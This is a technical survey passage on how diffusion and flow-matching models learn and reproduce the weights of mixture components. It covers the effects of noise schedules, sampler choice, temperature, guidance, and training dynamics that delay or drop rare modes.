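The factor 1 − Φ(D√α₁) is close to one half if the forward process brings the components together before it ends, and close to zero otherwise. Dennehy and colleagues report that the index grows with the distance between the components, but this can hold only up to some distance. The same numerical integration, with equal weights and a linear schedule, gives an index about 15 per cent lower at a distance of 20 than at 9. At a distance of 1,000 the index is about 0.0003, because the centres are still almost seven standard deviations apart when the process stops.

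The KL identity gives a stronger guarantee for a different weighting of the noise levels. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence is at least twice the square of the total variation. For two mixtures of the same well-separated components, the total variation is |γ − γ*|. So if the loss weights equal intervals of τ equally and the process runs until almost no signal is left, the index is at least 2. This holds for components of any shape, at any distance and in any dimension. In the running example, an error of 0.3 in the weights must raise the loss by at least 0.18, and the actual increase is 0.193. The lower index values of 0.37 and 0.27 come from how common schedules divide training time among the noise levels.

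All these guarantees need care when applied to a trained network. The bound with the index assumes that the learned scores are those of a mixture with the right components and a wrong weight, but a network's errors may not take that form. The training loss, unlike the loss in the bound, also includes a constant that no network can remove, because networks learn from the noise added to individual points. For unit-variance components under the linear schedule, this constant is at least 0.28 per dimension, or at least 280 in 1,000 dimensions. Learning weights of 0.5 and 0.5 instead of 0.8 and 0.2 would add only about 0.03 to the training loss.

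### The data-processing inequality

By the data-processing inequality, processing data without knowing γ cannot add information about γ. The table above is consistent with this, because although adding noise makes the score more sensitive to the weights, the noisy samples contain less information about γ, as the fall in the KL from 0.193 to 0.104 shows.

Dennehy and colleagues answer that a diffusion model generates samples from learned scores, not from noisy data. They represent a learned score as the true score plus random error of a given size. The information about γ in this imperfect score is proportional to the Fisher divergence, which is larger at intermediate noise than at zero noise. They prove that no procedure that is independent of γ can turn the imperfect clean score into the imperfect noisy one, so the inequality does not compare the two. The KL identity leads to the same conclusion,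 because the KL divergence can decrease at an increasing rate.

They also prove that, for any two-component mixture that meets their assumptions, the score at a suitable noise level gives a better worst-case guarantee for estimating γ than the clean score alone. The best estimate from the noisy score has a worst-case squared error of at most 2A²ε², where A and ε depend on the noise level, while no estimate from the clean score alone can guarantee less than 4A²ε². These bounds differ by only a factor of two, far less than the differences in the table would suggest, and Dennehy and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot check the result computationally.

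### Altered schedules

Dennehy and colleagues first tested the index on Gaussian mixtures in ten dimensions with a true weight of 0.6. They generated samples in 100 steps with the exact score, so training errors did not affect the results. To lower the index, they changed the schedule to pass more quickly through the noise levels where the score depends on the weight. For components nine standard deviations apart, these levels take up about half of an ordinary linear schedule, from t = 0.3 to t = 0.8. A sampler with 100 equal steps takes about 50 of them in this range, and passing through it ten times faster reduces that to about five.

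As the index fell, the mixture weights estimated by EM from the generated samples moved further from 0.6 and varied more. The component means and covariances stayed accurate under every schedule.

The bound does not explain this result, because an exact score has zero loss and the bound would then allow no error in the weight, whatever the index. The errors came from the size of the steps. The index probably predicts them because a schedule with a low index has few steps at the noise levels where the components overlap, and those are the levels at which a sample's component is determined.

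Another test compared diffusion sampling with Langevin sampling on the clean score, using a mixture with a wide gap. Even a Langevin run of length 100,000 gave the wrong proportions. Judging by plots of the densities, diffusion sampling gave the right proportions with both the exact score and a trained network.

They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, on the handwritten ones and eights in the MNIST dataset, and mixed the compressed images with weight γ* = 0.4. The diffusion model learned this mixture in 12 dimensions, and a classifier counted the ones and eights among its samples. With the linear schedule and 100 steps, the estimated weight was off by 1 per cent of its true value. With a schedule that cut the index tenfold, it was off by 31 per cent, although the generated digits looked about as good as those from the linear schedule.

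Both cases used the same network, and only the sampling schedule changed. The absolute errors are 0.004 and 0.12. An error of 0.12 is far too large to be sampling noise, but bringing the standard error down to 0.004 would take about 15,000 samples, so the 1 per cent error mainly indicates that the model had no large bias.

The exact score for digits is unknown, so Dennehy and colleagues estimated the index by training a separate diffusion model for each weight from 0.2 to 0.8 in steps of 0.02 and comparing the models' scores. The index was about five times larger than for the Gaussian mixture. They conclude that the guaranteed error in the weight is five times smaller at the same loss, but the bound applies to the squared error, so the guaranteed error is only about 2.2 times smaller.

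They also computed the index for other parameters of a Gaussian mixture. It is above 2 for the position of a component and above 0.6 for a parameter that changes its covariance. These values do not show whether weights are harder for a diffusion model to learn than the other parameters, because the index depends on the units of the parameter. Their position parameter runs from 0 to 1 while the component moves by 12, so the index per unit of distance is about 2/144, or 0.014, and there is no natural scale for comparing a weight with a distance.

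### Good samples from a wrong density

The loss of a diffusion model is an average over noise levels, and at low noise the score is still insensitive to the weights. OuYang and colleagues object that the average may therefore be insensitive too. High noise makes the components overlap and may determine their proportions at those levels, but this does not force the model to get the proportions right at the levels where the components are separated.

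Whether this affects the samples depends on how one uses the model. OuYang and colleagues study diffusion models that learn an energy, defined as minus the log density up to a constant, at each noise level. The gradient of the energy gives the score, so one trained network provides both a sampler and a density. They trained such models on a mixture of 40 Gaussians, with score matching alone and with score matching plus their classification loss.

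The table shows part of their results. The classification loss measures how well the densities at different noise levels fit together. It is the average negative log probability that the model gives to each point's true noise level. The sample error is the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between generated and real samples, multiplied by 100. Lower is better for both.

| Dimension | Training | Classification loss | Sample error |
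|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Score matching only | 9.2 | 0.99 |
| 8 | With classification | 4.4 | 0.69 |
| 32 | Score matching only | 85 | 1.20 |
| 32 | With classification | 4.0 | 1.20 |
| 128 | Score matching only | 384 | 1.99 |
| 128 | With classification | 4.4 | 3.54 |

Score matching alone produced good samples in every case, and in 128 dimensions they were better than those of the combined method. Its densities, however, were far off, and the error grew with the dimension. The objection therefore holds for the density but seems to matter much less for samples from the ordinary reverse process. Those samples divide among the components at high noise, where the score depends on the weights. At low noise, each sample already belongs to a component and needs only the local score to reach its final position. The maximum mean discrepancy does not measure component weights directly, though, so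 moderate reweighting could have gone unnoticed.

Samples do suffer when they are drawn from the learned clean density. OuYang and colleagues ran Langevin dynamics on the learned energies of two molecules, alanine dipeptide and chignolin, and got better results from the models trained with the classification loss. They also combined two models, for example to sample from a mixture of two learned mixtures with different weights. Such combinations use density values as well as scores, so the classification loss helped keep the proportions of the regions right.

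They also estimated the difference in free energy between alanine dipeptide in a solvent and in a vacuum. Free energy is minus the log of a normalising constant, which scores do not capture. Adding the classification loss to an existing method moved the estimate from 27.30 to 29.02, closer to the reference value of 29.43.

The classification loss works only if it compares noise levels that are far enough apart. OuYang and colleagues prove that, as two levels approach each other, it becomes a loss on how the log density changes with time. That loss can also miss wrong weights. If the components don't overlap and barely move between the two levels, a wrong weight multiplies the density near a component by the same factor at both levels, and the factor cancels. Comparing a low noise level with one where the components overlap avoids this. They also show that a penalty on violations of the Fokker–Planck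 equation, which describes how the density evolves under noise, has the same weakness, contrary to earlier claims.

### Proofs about learning mixtures

In *Diffusion-based Denoising Beats Vanilla Score Matching in Parameter Estimation*, Lütke Schwienhorst, Klein and Lederer (2026) study a mixture of two unit-variance Gaussians with known centres. They estimate the weight, the only unknown, from n data points by clean score matching and by the diffusion loss. When they plot each loss against the candidate weight for centres at ±5, the clean score matching loss is almost flat, while the diffusion loss has a clear minimum, much like the likelihood.

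Their error bound for clean score matching gets worse as the components move apart, but their bound for the diffusion loss does not, provided that the forward process runs long enough for the distance between the centres. Dennehy and colleagues' bound has the same condition. Like Koehler and colleagues, they attribute the weakness of the clean score to isoperimetry. The isoperimetric constant is the smallest ratio, over all cuts, of the density along the cut to the probability on its smaller side. It is about 0.8 for a single unit-variance Gaussian. For an equal mixture of two such Gaussians centred at ±5, the cut through the middle gives a ratio of 0.000003.

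Other proofs treat more of the mixture as unknown. According to Luo and Hashemi, Shah and colleagues proved in 2023 that gradient descent on the diffusion objective can find the centres of Gaussians with equal weights. The weights were known in advance, so the result does not show whether the method can learn them. Chewi and colleagues showed in 2025 that, for parametric models in general, the diffusion loss eventually matches the accuracy of maximum likelihood, but they assumed that the estimate converges to the true parameters.

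Luo and Hashemi remove that assumption for their mixtures of two regression lines, with both the slope and the weights unknown. As the data grow, the errors in both approach the same distribution as under maximum likelihood. The signal left at the end of the forward process has to tend to zero, but it may do so at any rate. For the two equal Gaussians at ±5 in the previous section, matching the accuracy of maximum likelihood would cut the data needed from 60 million points to about 100.

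These theorems assume a formula for the score with only a few unknown parameters, whereas a neural network has to learn the whole score function. Other results guarantee, without assuming such a formula, that the learned distribution is close to the true one in total variation, using a number of training points that grows polynomially with the dimension. *Learning general Gaussian mixtures with efficient score matching* (2024) proves a guarantee of this kind for mixtures whose components can have unequal weights and different covariances. The proof groups components with similar means and covariances. These guarantees hold for learning procedures designed for Gaussian mixtures, not for the networks that people normally train.

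A small total variation distance limits the error in the weights, because the generated weight of a well-separated component can differ from its true weight by at most about that distance. A rare component could still be missing if its true weight is no larger than this bound.

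## How the sampling procedure changes the proportions

Two samplers can produce quite different mode proportions from the same trained network, as the altered schedules of Dennehy and colleagues did. The proportions depend on where sampling starts, whether the sampler adds noise along the way, and how many steps it takes. Some methods also change the proportions on purpose.

### When a sample commits to a component

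Let u = √α be the factor by which the forward process has shrunk the data. During sampling, u grows from almost 0 to 1, and the noisy centres of the running example move apart from 0 to ±5. A deterministic sampler draws a random starting point and then follows a fixed path. For unit-variance components, the path obeys

dx/du = Σ_k r_k(x) μ_k

so each sample moves at a speed equal to the average centre, weighted by the responsibilities at its current position. At u = 0 the responsibilities equal the true weights, and every sample moves at 3, the mean of the data. Near the end, a sample moves at either 5 or −5, depending on its component.

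In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) used a cloning experiment to find when a sample's final component becomes settled. They ran a random sampler, which adds fresh noise at every step, down to some noise level, then copied the sample and let both copies continue with independent noise. For two equally weighted Gaussians, the probability that both copies end in the same component is the average of r² + (1 − r)², where r is the responsibility of one component for the copied sample. With unit variances, this probability is 0.60 when the noisy centres are at ±0.5, 0.775 at ±1, 0.97 at ±2 and 0.998 at ±3.

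Biroli and colleagues call the commitment of samples to a mode speciation, and place it at the noise level where Λα = 1, with Λ the largest variance of the data along any direction. For two distant Gaussians of equal weight, the noisy centres are then at about ±1, and the score depends most on the weights at this same noise level. *Blink of an eye* (2025) proves that the range of noise levels in which samples commit does not widen with the dimension, if one measures time by −log u.

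Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, had described the same transition in terms of stability. Their simplest dataset has two points, at −1 and 1. While u is below √(√2 − 1), about 0.64, a random sampler pulls every sample back towards the middle, so early random movements have little lasting effect. Above that value the middle is unstable, and small movements grow until the sample settles on one side. A formula in *Nonequilbrium physics of generative diffusion models* (2024) extends this to Gaussians. For unit variances, the change happens when the noisy centres are at ±0.71. The difference from ±1 is unimportant because samples settle on a side gradually.

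With more components, the sampler determines a sample's component in several stages. *Critical windows* (2024) proves that, for mixtures with a hierarchy of clusters, the sampler determines the coarse cluster at higher noise than the fine one. For example, with centres at −12, −8, 8 and 12, it determines the sample's side of zero when α is around 0.01, and which of the two centres on that side the sample ends up near when α is around 0.25.

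An error that moves samples before or while they commit to a component can change the proportions. After that, the same error distorts the component's shape but barely changes its weight.

### Starting from the wrong distribution

The forward process never removes the data completely, but samplers usually start from a standard Gaussian, N(0, 1), as if it did. In the running example, if sampling starts when the noisy centres are still at ±0.5, the correct starting distribution is 0.8 N(0.5, 1) + 0.2 N(−0.5, 1).

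In one dimension, the paths of a deterministic sampler can't cross, so samples keep their order. The lowest 20 per cent of the correct starting distribution ends in the smaller component. The dividing point is −0.602, because the larger component has 13.5 per cent of its probability below it and the smaller has 45.9 per cent:

0.8 × 0.135 + 0.2 × 0.459 = 0.200

A standard Gaussian has 27.4 per cent of its probability below −0.602. If the sampler starts from that Gaussian and makes no other error, the larger component gets a weight of 0.726 instead of 0.8.

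With a random sampler, a sample at x ends in component k with probability r_k(x), the responsibility of that component. The responsibility of the larger component averages 0.8 over the correct starting distribution and 0.761 over a standard Gaussian. The table gives both averages for other starting points.

| Noisy centres at the start | Deterministic sampler | Random sampler |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0.675 | 0.700 |
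| ±0.5 | 0.726 | 0.761 |
| ±0.25 | 0.760 | 0.789 |
| ±0.1 | 0.784 | 0.798 |

When little signal is left, the deterministic sampler's error is proportional to u and the random sampler's error is proportional to u². The linear schedule from the previous section ends with the centres at ±0.03, where the deterministic sampler still gives a proportion of 0.794 and the random sampler gives 0.800.

Most of the error comes from starting with the wrong mean. The correct starting distribution has mean 0.3 and variance 1.16. Correcting only the mean, by starting the deterministic sampler from N(0.3, 1), gives a weight of 0.82, and correcting the variance too gives 0.80. Raya and Ambrogioni propose correcting both for fast samplers, which take few steps. They start late, just before the middle becomes unstable, and draw the starting points from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the noisy data.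 They call the method a proof of concept because the full covariance is too large to compute for high-resolution images.

When image models were started late from an uncorrected standard Gaussian, image quality hardly changed up to a certain starting time and then fell sharply. *The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models* (2023) counts this among the evidence that trained networks have such transitions too.

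### Deterministic and random samplers

The table assumes exact scores. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2025) studied learned scores in *On the Collapse Errors Induced by the Deterministic Sampler for Diffusion Models* and found that deterministic samplers concentrate samples too much in small regions of the data space. They call these collapse errors.

The main test is an equal mixture of two Gaussians in ten dimensions. Every coordinate is −1 at one centre and 1 at the other. The variance is 0.2, so the centres are about 14 standard deviations apart. A network with two layers of 1,000 units was trained on 50,000 points. With deterministic sampling, sharp peaks appeared in the first coordinate at the very start and persisted to the end.

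The peaks come from errors in the learned velocity that stay nearly the same from one noise level to the next. A deterministic sampler repeats such an error at every step, so neighbouring samples drift into the same narrow path. The fresh noise in a random sampler moves samples to places where the error is different, so the errors partly cancel. Zhang, Liao and colleagues confirmed that velocity errors at different times are much less correlated along a random sampler's paths than along a deterministic sampler's. Adding one noisy correction after each deterministic step also reduced the collapse. Their comparison is somewhat biased toward the random sampler, which took 1,000 steps while the deterministic one took 100.

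The paper's metric counts how many neighbours each sample has within a fixed distance and compares the most crowded samples with the most crowded training points. The paper doesn't measure component weights, and a component can be full of sharp peaks and still have the right weight. The paper also notes that collapse can occur within a single mode.

Still, errors this early could well affect the weights. The peaks were already visible a fifth of the way through sampling, when the noisy centres were only at ±0.13 along the line joining them. If the errors had moved every sample by 0.1 along that line, a deterministic sampler would have shifted the weights by about 4 percentage points. A random sampler would have shifted them by about 0.6 points, because most of its samples could still have ended up at either peak.

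The cause they identify does the most damage at high noise levels, which determine the proportions. Wider networks fitted the score better at low noise but worse at high noise, where the task is almost trivial. Networks trained only at high noise didn't have this problem, so learning the low-noise levels must have interfered. Training separate networks for high and low noise reduced the interference, as did a direct connection from the network's input to its output.

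### The number of steps

A sampler with few steps can overweight the largest component even if the score and the starting distribution are exact. At the start of the running example, every sample moves at speed 3 towards the mean of the data. The correct speeds soon begin to differ, but during a large step all samples keep moving at 3, which carries some samples to the right when they should have gone left. A small step avoids this because the sampler updates the speeds sooner.

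The table gives the weight of the larger component if the sampler makes one large step and then follows the exact deterministic path.

| Noisy centres after the large step | Weight of the larger component |
|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 0.82 |
| ±1 | 0.85 |
| ±2 | 0.93 |
| ±3 | 0.98 |

Under the linear schedule, the centres move from ±0.5 to ±3 between t = 0.68 and t = 0.32. A sampler with 100 equal steps takes about 36 of them in this range, while a sampler with five steps takes one or two.

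A similar bias appears in Raya and Ambrogioni's experiment on photographs of celebrities. They generated 50,000 faces with five steps of DDIM, a common deterministic sampler, and used face-analysis software to estimate each person's race. The share of white faces, the largest group in the training set, rose, and the shares of the other groups fell. The Gaussian late start brought the shares closer to those of the training set. The late start changes both the starting distribution and the placement of the steps, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and the software's labels are imperfect.

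Theory often treats the step size as a separate source of error. *Geometry-Aware Discretization Error of Diffusion Models* (2026) derives the effect of finite steps on the mean and covariance of Gaussian data, which have no weights to get wrong. For flow models, Roy and colleagues use a bound that applies to any data:

W² ≤ C (S/K² + ε²)

W is the Wasserstein distance between the generated and real data, which measures how far the generated samples would have to move to match the real data. K is the number of steps, S measures how much the velocity changes along the exact paths, ε² is the average squared error of the learned velocity, and C is a constant. Taking more steps reduces only the S/K² term.

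In their test on four Gaussians, ε² dominates, and a correction cut the error in component mass from 0.087 to 0.025 at 32 steps. The original model, the teacher, had far too strong a penalty on large coefficients, so its velocities were too small and its samples blurred the four components together. Training a student on the teacher's own predictions shrank the velocities further and increased the velocity error.

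Roy and colleagues therefore went in the opposite direction, moving the teacher away from the student by about 6.5 times the difference between them. One round of this was enough to reach the lower error. The distance to the target also fell at the other step counts they tried, so the teacher's wrong weights came mainly from its velocities.

### Temperature sampling

Flattening a density with a power b below 1 helps Langevin samples cross gaps, with a change in the weights as a side effect. Temperature sampling uses that change on purpose, to make rare components more common. A power above 1 makes them rarer instead. Physicists call 1/b the temperature. With any number of well-separated components of the same shape, the target weights are

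π_k^b / Σ_j π_j^b

The score of the new density is b times the old one, but Li and colleagues show that multiplying the learned score by b at every noise level also widens the components. Near a component whose noisy variance is σ², raising the density to the power b gives a Gaussian with variance σ²/b, so b = 0.5 doubles the variance. They correct this by querying the network at a lower noise level, where the variance is bσ², and then multiplying its score by b. This keeps the variance at σ² while still changing the weights.

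They tested the corrected method on their three narrow Gaussians with weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, using a random sampler and 10,000 samples for each value of b. The table lists the shares of the three components in that order, in per cent.

| Power b | Target shares | Measured shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38.1, 30.9, 30.9 | 46.4, 22.7, 30.9 |
| 0.5 | 58.6, 20.7, 20.7 | 64.0, 16.7, 19.2 |
| 1 | 80, 10, 10 | 79.4, 9.1, 11.5 |
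| 5 | 100, 0, 0 | 99.9, 0.1, 0.1 |

The shares move toward the correct values but don't reach them. At b = 0.1, the largest component's share is still 8 percentage points too high, and the second component accounts for the entire shortfall. Sampling error is only about half a point.

The derivation assumes that the components remain separate after noising, but they overlap at the noise levels where samples commit to a component. At very high noise, the data look like a single Gaussian with mean x̄ and variance σ². The corrected score there is b(x̄ − x)/(bσ²), which simplifies to the ordinary score, (x̄ − x)/σ². In the running example, b = 0.5 should give weights of 0.67 and 0.33, whose mean is 1.67, but the sampler still pulls early samples towards 3. The temperature takes effect only once the components have begun to separate, which is probably why the measured shares fall short of the target.

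Li and colleagues also tested image models by changing the temperature during only one third of the sampling steps at a time. Changing it in the first third altered the overall composition of the images, while changing it in the last third altered only fine details. These results fit the theory of commitment.

### Guidance towards a reference sample

Temperature can only make the weights more or less equal. *MMD Guidance* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Jamali and colleagues, 2026) steers a trained model towards arbitrary weights using a small set of reference points. After each sampling step, it moves every sample slightly to reduce the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the current batch and the reference set. This pulls samples towards the reference points and pushes them away from each other, much like the training of drifting models.

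One experiment used a model trained on eight equally weighted Gaussians. The reference set contained only two of the eight, with weights drawn to be very unequal, on average about 0.09 and 0.91. Without guidance, the model produced all eight components about equally often. With guidance, most samples came from the two chosen components, in proportions close to those of the reference set, judging by the plots.

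This requires repulsion between samples. In tests without it, the samples crowded into a small region instead of covering every component, because nothing pushed them away from groups that already had too many. The accuracy of the weights also depends on the size of the reference set. In a set of 100 points, the share of a component with weight 0.8 has a standard error of 0.04, which guidance cannot correct.

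### Classifier-free guidance

Image generators use classifier-free guidance to follow a prompt or a class label more closely. The network learns two scores, s_c for data of class c and s for all data. Sampling then uses

s + w (s_c − s)

with a guidance strength w above 1. If the result were the exact score of the density p_c^w p^(1−w), it would be easy to work out the weights. A component with weight a_k within the class would get a new weight proportional to

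a_k P(c|k)^(w−1)

where P(c|k) is the share of component k's data that belongs to class c. Guidance would therefore favour components that are typical of the class and suppress those it shares with others. Take a class with two equally weighted components, one of which belongs wholly to the class while half of the other's data come from other classes. With w = 3, the weights would change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2.

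Actual sampling gives different proportions from the formula, because the sum of two noisy scores is not the score of the noisy version of that density. Consider three equally weighted unit-variance Gaussians at −5, 0 and 5, where the class consists of the components at 0 and 5. Neither is shared with another class, so the formula leaves their weights at 0.5 each. At the start of sampling, the class mean is 2.5 and the overall mean is 0. With w = 3, guidance moves every sample at a speed of 3 × 2.5 − 2 × 0 = 7.5 instead of the correct 2.5. Following the deterministic path numerically with exact scores puts about 87 per cent of the samples in the component at 5. Guidance pushes samples away from the rest of the data, so the component farthest from it gains weight.

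In *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026) measured the same kind of error in a related task. They combined three models as p₁p₂/p₀ by adding the scores of p₁ and p₂ and subtracting the score of p₀. The base p₀ had six equally weighted Gaussians on a grid, and p₁ and p₂ each covered four of them, with two in common, so the target should contain those two in equal shares.

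Adding up the exact scores gave a distance of 1.21 from the target, about what results from moving a third of the samples by three units, the horizontal spacing of the grid. Feynman–Kac correction, which runs many samples together and repeatedly discards or copies them to keep the proportions right, reduced the distance to 0.08 with 256 samples. With scores learned from 10,000 points, the correction reduced the distance from 1.17 to 0.14, so nearly all of the error here came from the sampling rule.

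Correction works less well if the target lies where the models had little training data. In a second mixture of that kind, the distance with learned scores fell from 3.96 to 2.17 with 16 samples run together, then rose to 2.67 with 256 because the correction amplified errors in the scores. All these distances reflect both wrong weights and samples that fall between the components, and Soiffer and colleagues don't report the weights separately.

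Guidance can also make previously harmless score errors matter. Some errors circulate probability around a distribution without changing it. In a test on five Gaussians, *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models* (2026) adds error to the scores and finds that errors of this kind make up about 47 per cent of the error added to the class score and 32 to 38 per cent of that added to the overall score. These errors are harmless only when samples follow the distribution that the score belongs to, and guided samples follow neither the class distribution nor the overall one.

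## Flow matching on components of unequal weight

The proportions in the samples also depend on when training stops. A flow-matching network tends to learn heavy components before light ones, so a run that ends too early can produce good samples from most of a mixture and none from the rest.

In this section, time runs from noise at t = 0 to data at t = 1, the reverse of the convention in the first section. For a noise point ε and a data point x, the straight path is x_t = (1 − t)ε + t x, and the network v minimises

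L = E ∫₀¹ ‖v(x_t, t) − (x − ε)‖² dt

As before, the network learns the average velocity of the paths that cross at each place. If all components have the same variance in every direction, this average is

u(x, t) = c(t) x + (1 − t c(t)) Σ_k r_k(x, t) μ_k

where c(t) depends only on the variances and r_k(x, t) is the responsibility of component k for the noisy point x. The true weights enter through the responsibilities.

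The component weights also affect how fast the network learns. A share π_k of the paths ends in component k, so the loss is L = Σ_k π_k L_k, where L_k is the average loss on those paths. A component of weight 0.01 therefore adds only a hundredth of its own loss and gradient to the total.

### Linear flows

*The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (Brandon, Loureiro and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect in a linear flow with velocity v = Wx, which is simple enough to solve exactly. A linear flow can't divide one Gaussian into several, so sampling starts from a mixture with as many components as the data and the same weights. The starting means μ_k and the target means μ*_k all have length R and are at right angles to one another. The correct W rotates each starting mean by a quarter turn onto its target, and the training paths follow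 this rotation instead of straight lines. Since a perfect solution exists, any failure must come from training.

When the components had equal weights, the flow learned all of them, even as their number grew. With weights 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90, the loss of a two-layer version, v = W₂W₁x, fell in steps. The flow learned to carry the heaviest component to its target first, then the one of weight 0.09, and the lightest last.

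Gradient descent changes W in proportion to the remaining error multiplied by a matrix C, the average of x xᵀ along the paths. In the plane of μ_k and μ*_k, this matrix has two eigenvalues,

σ² + 0.82 π_k R² and σ² + 0.18 π_k R²

where σ² is the variance of each component. The network has to learn one direction for each eigenvalue, and the time this takes is inversely proportional to the eigenvalue. When the components are narrow compared with R, the time to learn component k therefore grows as 1/π_k.

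The steps come from the two layers. Let a be the strength with which the product W₂W₁ represents one direction, and λ the eigenvalue for that direction. If the two layers start out equally strong in that direction, then, up to the choice of time unit,

da/dτ = 2λ a (1.57 − a)

where τ is training time and 1.57 is a quarter turn in radians. At a = 0 the gradient is zero although the loss is not at its minimum, which makes this a saddle point. Training starts with tiny weights, so a grows exponentially from almost nothing. The loss stays flat for most of this time and then drops quickly as a approaches 1.57. The final value is the same for every component, so the true weight affects the speed of learning and nothing else.

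The table gives the learning times that follow from these formulas if σ is negligible. The unit is the time the network takes to learn the first direction of the heaviest component.

| True weight | First direction learned | Both directions learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 0.09 | 10 | 45 |
| 0.01 | 90 | 405 |

When the network has learned only a component's first direction, the flow moves that component part of the way, to 0.21 μ_k + 0.79 μ*_k, and the measured overlaps paused at about 0.79. The component is then 0.3R from its correct position, which is three standard deviations if R is ten standard deviations, so about half of its samples would fail the usual test for high quality. If the weights of two components differ by less than a factor of 4.5, the network learns the first direction of the lighter one before the second direction of the heavier one, so it doesn't learn the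 components strictly one at a time.

The σ² terms limit the 1/π_k law. If R is ten standard deviations, the component of weight 0.01 takes about 15 times as long to learn as the one of weight 0.90, rather than 90 times as long. The samples of the heavy component spread a little in every direction, so in a linear model they also help the network learn the light component. Brandon and colleagues checked the theory by varying the smallest of three weights between 0.01 and 0.3. The learning times of both the one-layer and two-layer models followed a power law in the inverse of the smaller eigenvalue, with an exponent close to the predicted 1.

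They also describe the delay in terms of rank. The gradient combines two operators, one built from the points along the paths and one from the errors at those points, and if either has a few dominant directions, so does the gradient. They measure an operator's rank as the sum of its singular values divided by the largest. For three components with negligible spread, the rank of the path operator is 4.4 with equal weights and 2.1 with weights 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. In the linear model, the eigenvalues already contain this information. The rank could be more useful in larger networks, where nobody can compute the learning times by hand.

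### Non-linear networks

A linear flow that has not yet learned a component leaves that component's samples near their starting points, outside the data. A non-linear network that starts from a single Gaussian can send those samples to components it has already learned, which looks like ordinary mode dropping.

Brandon and colleagues trained such a network on Gaussians with a standard deviation of 0.1. The network has one hidden layer of 64 units. Its output replaces the sum Σ_k r_k μ_k in the formula for u, while the functions of time come from the formula. The component weights fell steeply, with the second an eighth of the first. The generated density moved to the heaviest component first and spread to the second a few thousand iterations later. By the time the loss levelled off, the density covered every component. The rank of the first layer's weight matrix rose each time the network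 learned a new component.

The experiment measuring the delay used three components in the plane. The smallest weight, π_min, varied from 0.04 to 0.16, and the other two weights were equal. The learning time was proportional to π_min^(−0.72 ± 0.01). Reducing π_min from 0.16 to 0.04 therefore multiplies the time by 4^0.72, or about 2.7, whereas the linear theory predicts a factor of 4.

This comparison is indirect. In the linear models, a component counted as learned when the loss on its paths fell below a threshold. In the non-linear test, it counted as learned at the first iteration when any generated sample came close to its centre. The component may reach its proper share of samples much later, at a time that scales differently with its weight. The theory also assumes plain gradient descent, but the listed optimiser is Adam, which enlarges small gradients by dividing each parameter's gradient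 by a measure of its recent size.

An experiment on handwritten digits answers part of this objection. Brandon and colleagues trained a network with 512 hidden units on two MNIST classes, using plain gradient descent with a small learning rate. They multiplied the loss on one class by w and the loss on the other by 1 − w, which is equivalent to changing the proportions in the data. Across twelve models with w between 0.1 and 0.5, the learning time of the lighter class followed a power law with an exponent of 0.749. A class with a weight of 0.1 takes about 3.3 times as long to learn as one with a weight of 0.5. Because the experiment used plain gradient descent and measured learning time by the loss on the lighter class, neither Adam nor the one-sample rule can explain why the exponent is below 1.

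Neither non-linear test reports the generated weights. They may not be exact in the mixture tests even after long training, because the hidden layer receives the position x but not the time t, and the responsibilities depend on both. A network that must use the same function for all times can cover every component and still get the proportions wrong.

### What a fixed training budget leaves out

If learning time grows as 1/π_k, a model trained for a given number of steps learns every component above some weight and none far below it. Doubling the number of steps halves that minimum weight. If learning time instead grows as 1/π_k^0.72, doubling the steps reaches components about 2.6 times lighter. Brandon and colleagues call the result effective collapse. The samples look as if the model has permanently dropped its rare components, although it would have learned them with more steps.

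A missing component of small weight is hard to detect from the loss curve. In the linear model with narrow components, each component's share of the initial loss equals its weight, so the loss has already fallen by 99 per cent when only the component of weight 0.01 is missing. In practice detection is even harder, because the loss on individual paths never reaches zero and its fluctuations can hide the last per cent.

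The order of learning also depends on the components' widths and positions. Brandon and colleagues give all their components the same width. Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics*, analysed a diffusion model with one trainable layer on mixtures whose components differ in width. They found that width matters most, and that the model learns wider components first. Unequal weights have a smaller effect but can sometimes reverse the order. They also found an advantage for components centred near the origin, whereas in the linear flow a larger R speeds up learning. The 1/π_k law is therefore best read as a rule for components that differ only in weight.

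Their model also shows a drawback of training for longer. On a finite training set, a diffusion model first learns the distribution and later starts to memorise individual points, and Nicoletti and colleagues found that components go through these stages at different speeds. Extra steps that bring in a missing component could therefore make the diffusion model copy training points from another component. They compared the theory with larger networks trained on images of clothing and found good qualitative agreement.

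### Collapse that more training does not cure

Flow matching learns from data points, so every component contributes to the gradient. Models fitted by reverse KL to a known density learn only from their own samples and can permanently miss some components.

Brandon and colleagues trained a one-layer linear flow this way. As before, the starting and target mixtures had the same number of components, and a rotation would have matched them perfectly. All components had equal weight. Runs with different random initializations still ended at different KL values, with different numbers of components missing. In each collapsed run, the flow sent two starting components to the same target component and left another target component empty.

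The flow at first only squeezed the starting components together, then assigned them to targets in a short second phase of training. Brandon and colleagues proved that the gradient is zero at the collapsed solutions, so further training does not change a run that has reached one, and their experiments indicate that training tends to converge to them. In a worked example with seven components, the flow shrinks the distance between the two merged components to about a quarter of its original value. The doubled component has a generated weight of 2/7 and the empty one has none, which adds only (2/7) log 2, or 0.20, to the reverse KL.

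Moving the means outwards speeds up learning in linear flow matching but can cause mode collapse in variational inference. *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* fits a mixture of two unit-variance Gaussians to another such mixture, whose centres lie at distance R on either side of the origin, and finds that collapse occurs above a critical R. If the model's mixture weights are fixed at the correct values, both of its means can drift to the same target component. If the weights are trainable, both means first move towards the same target component, and then the weight of one falls towards zero.

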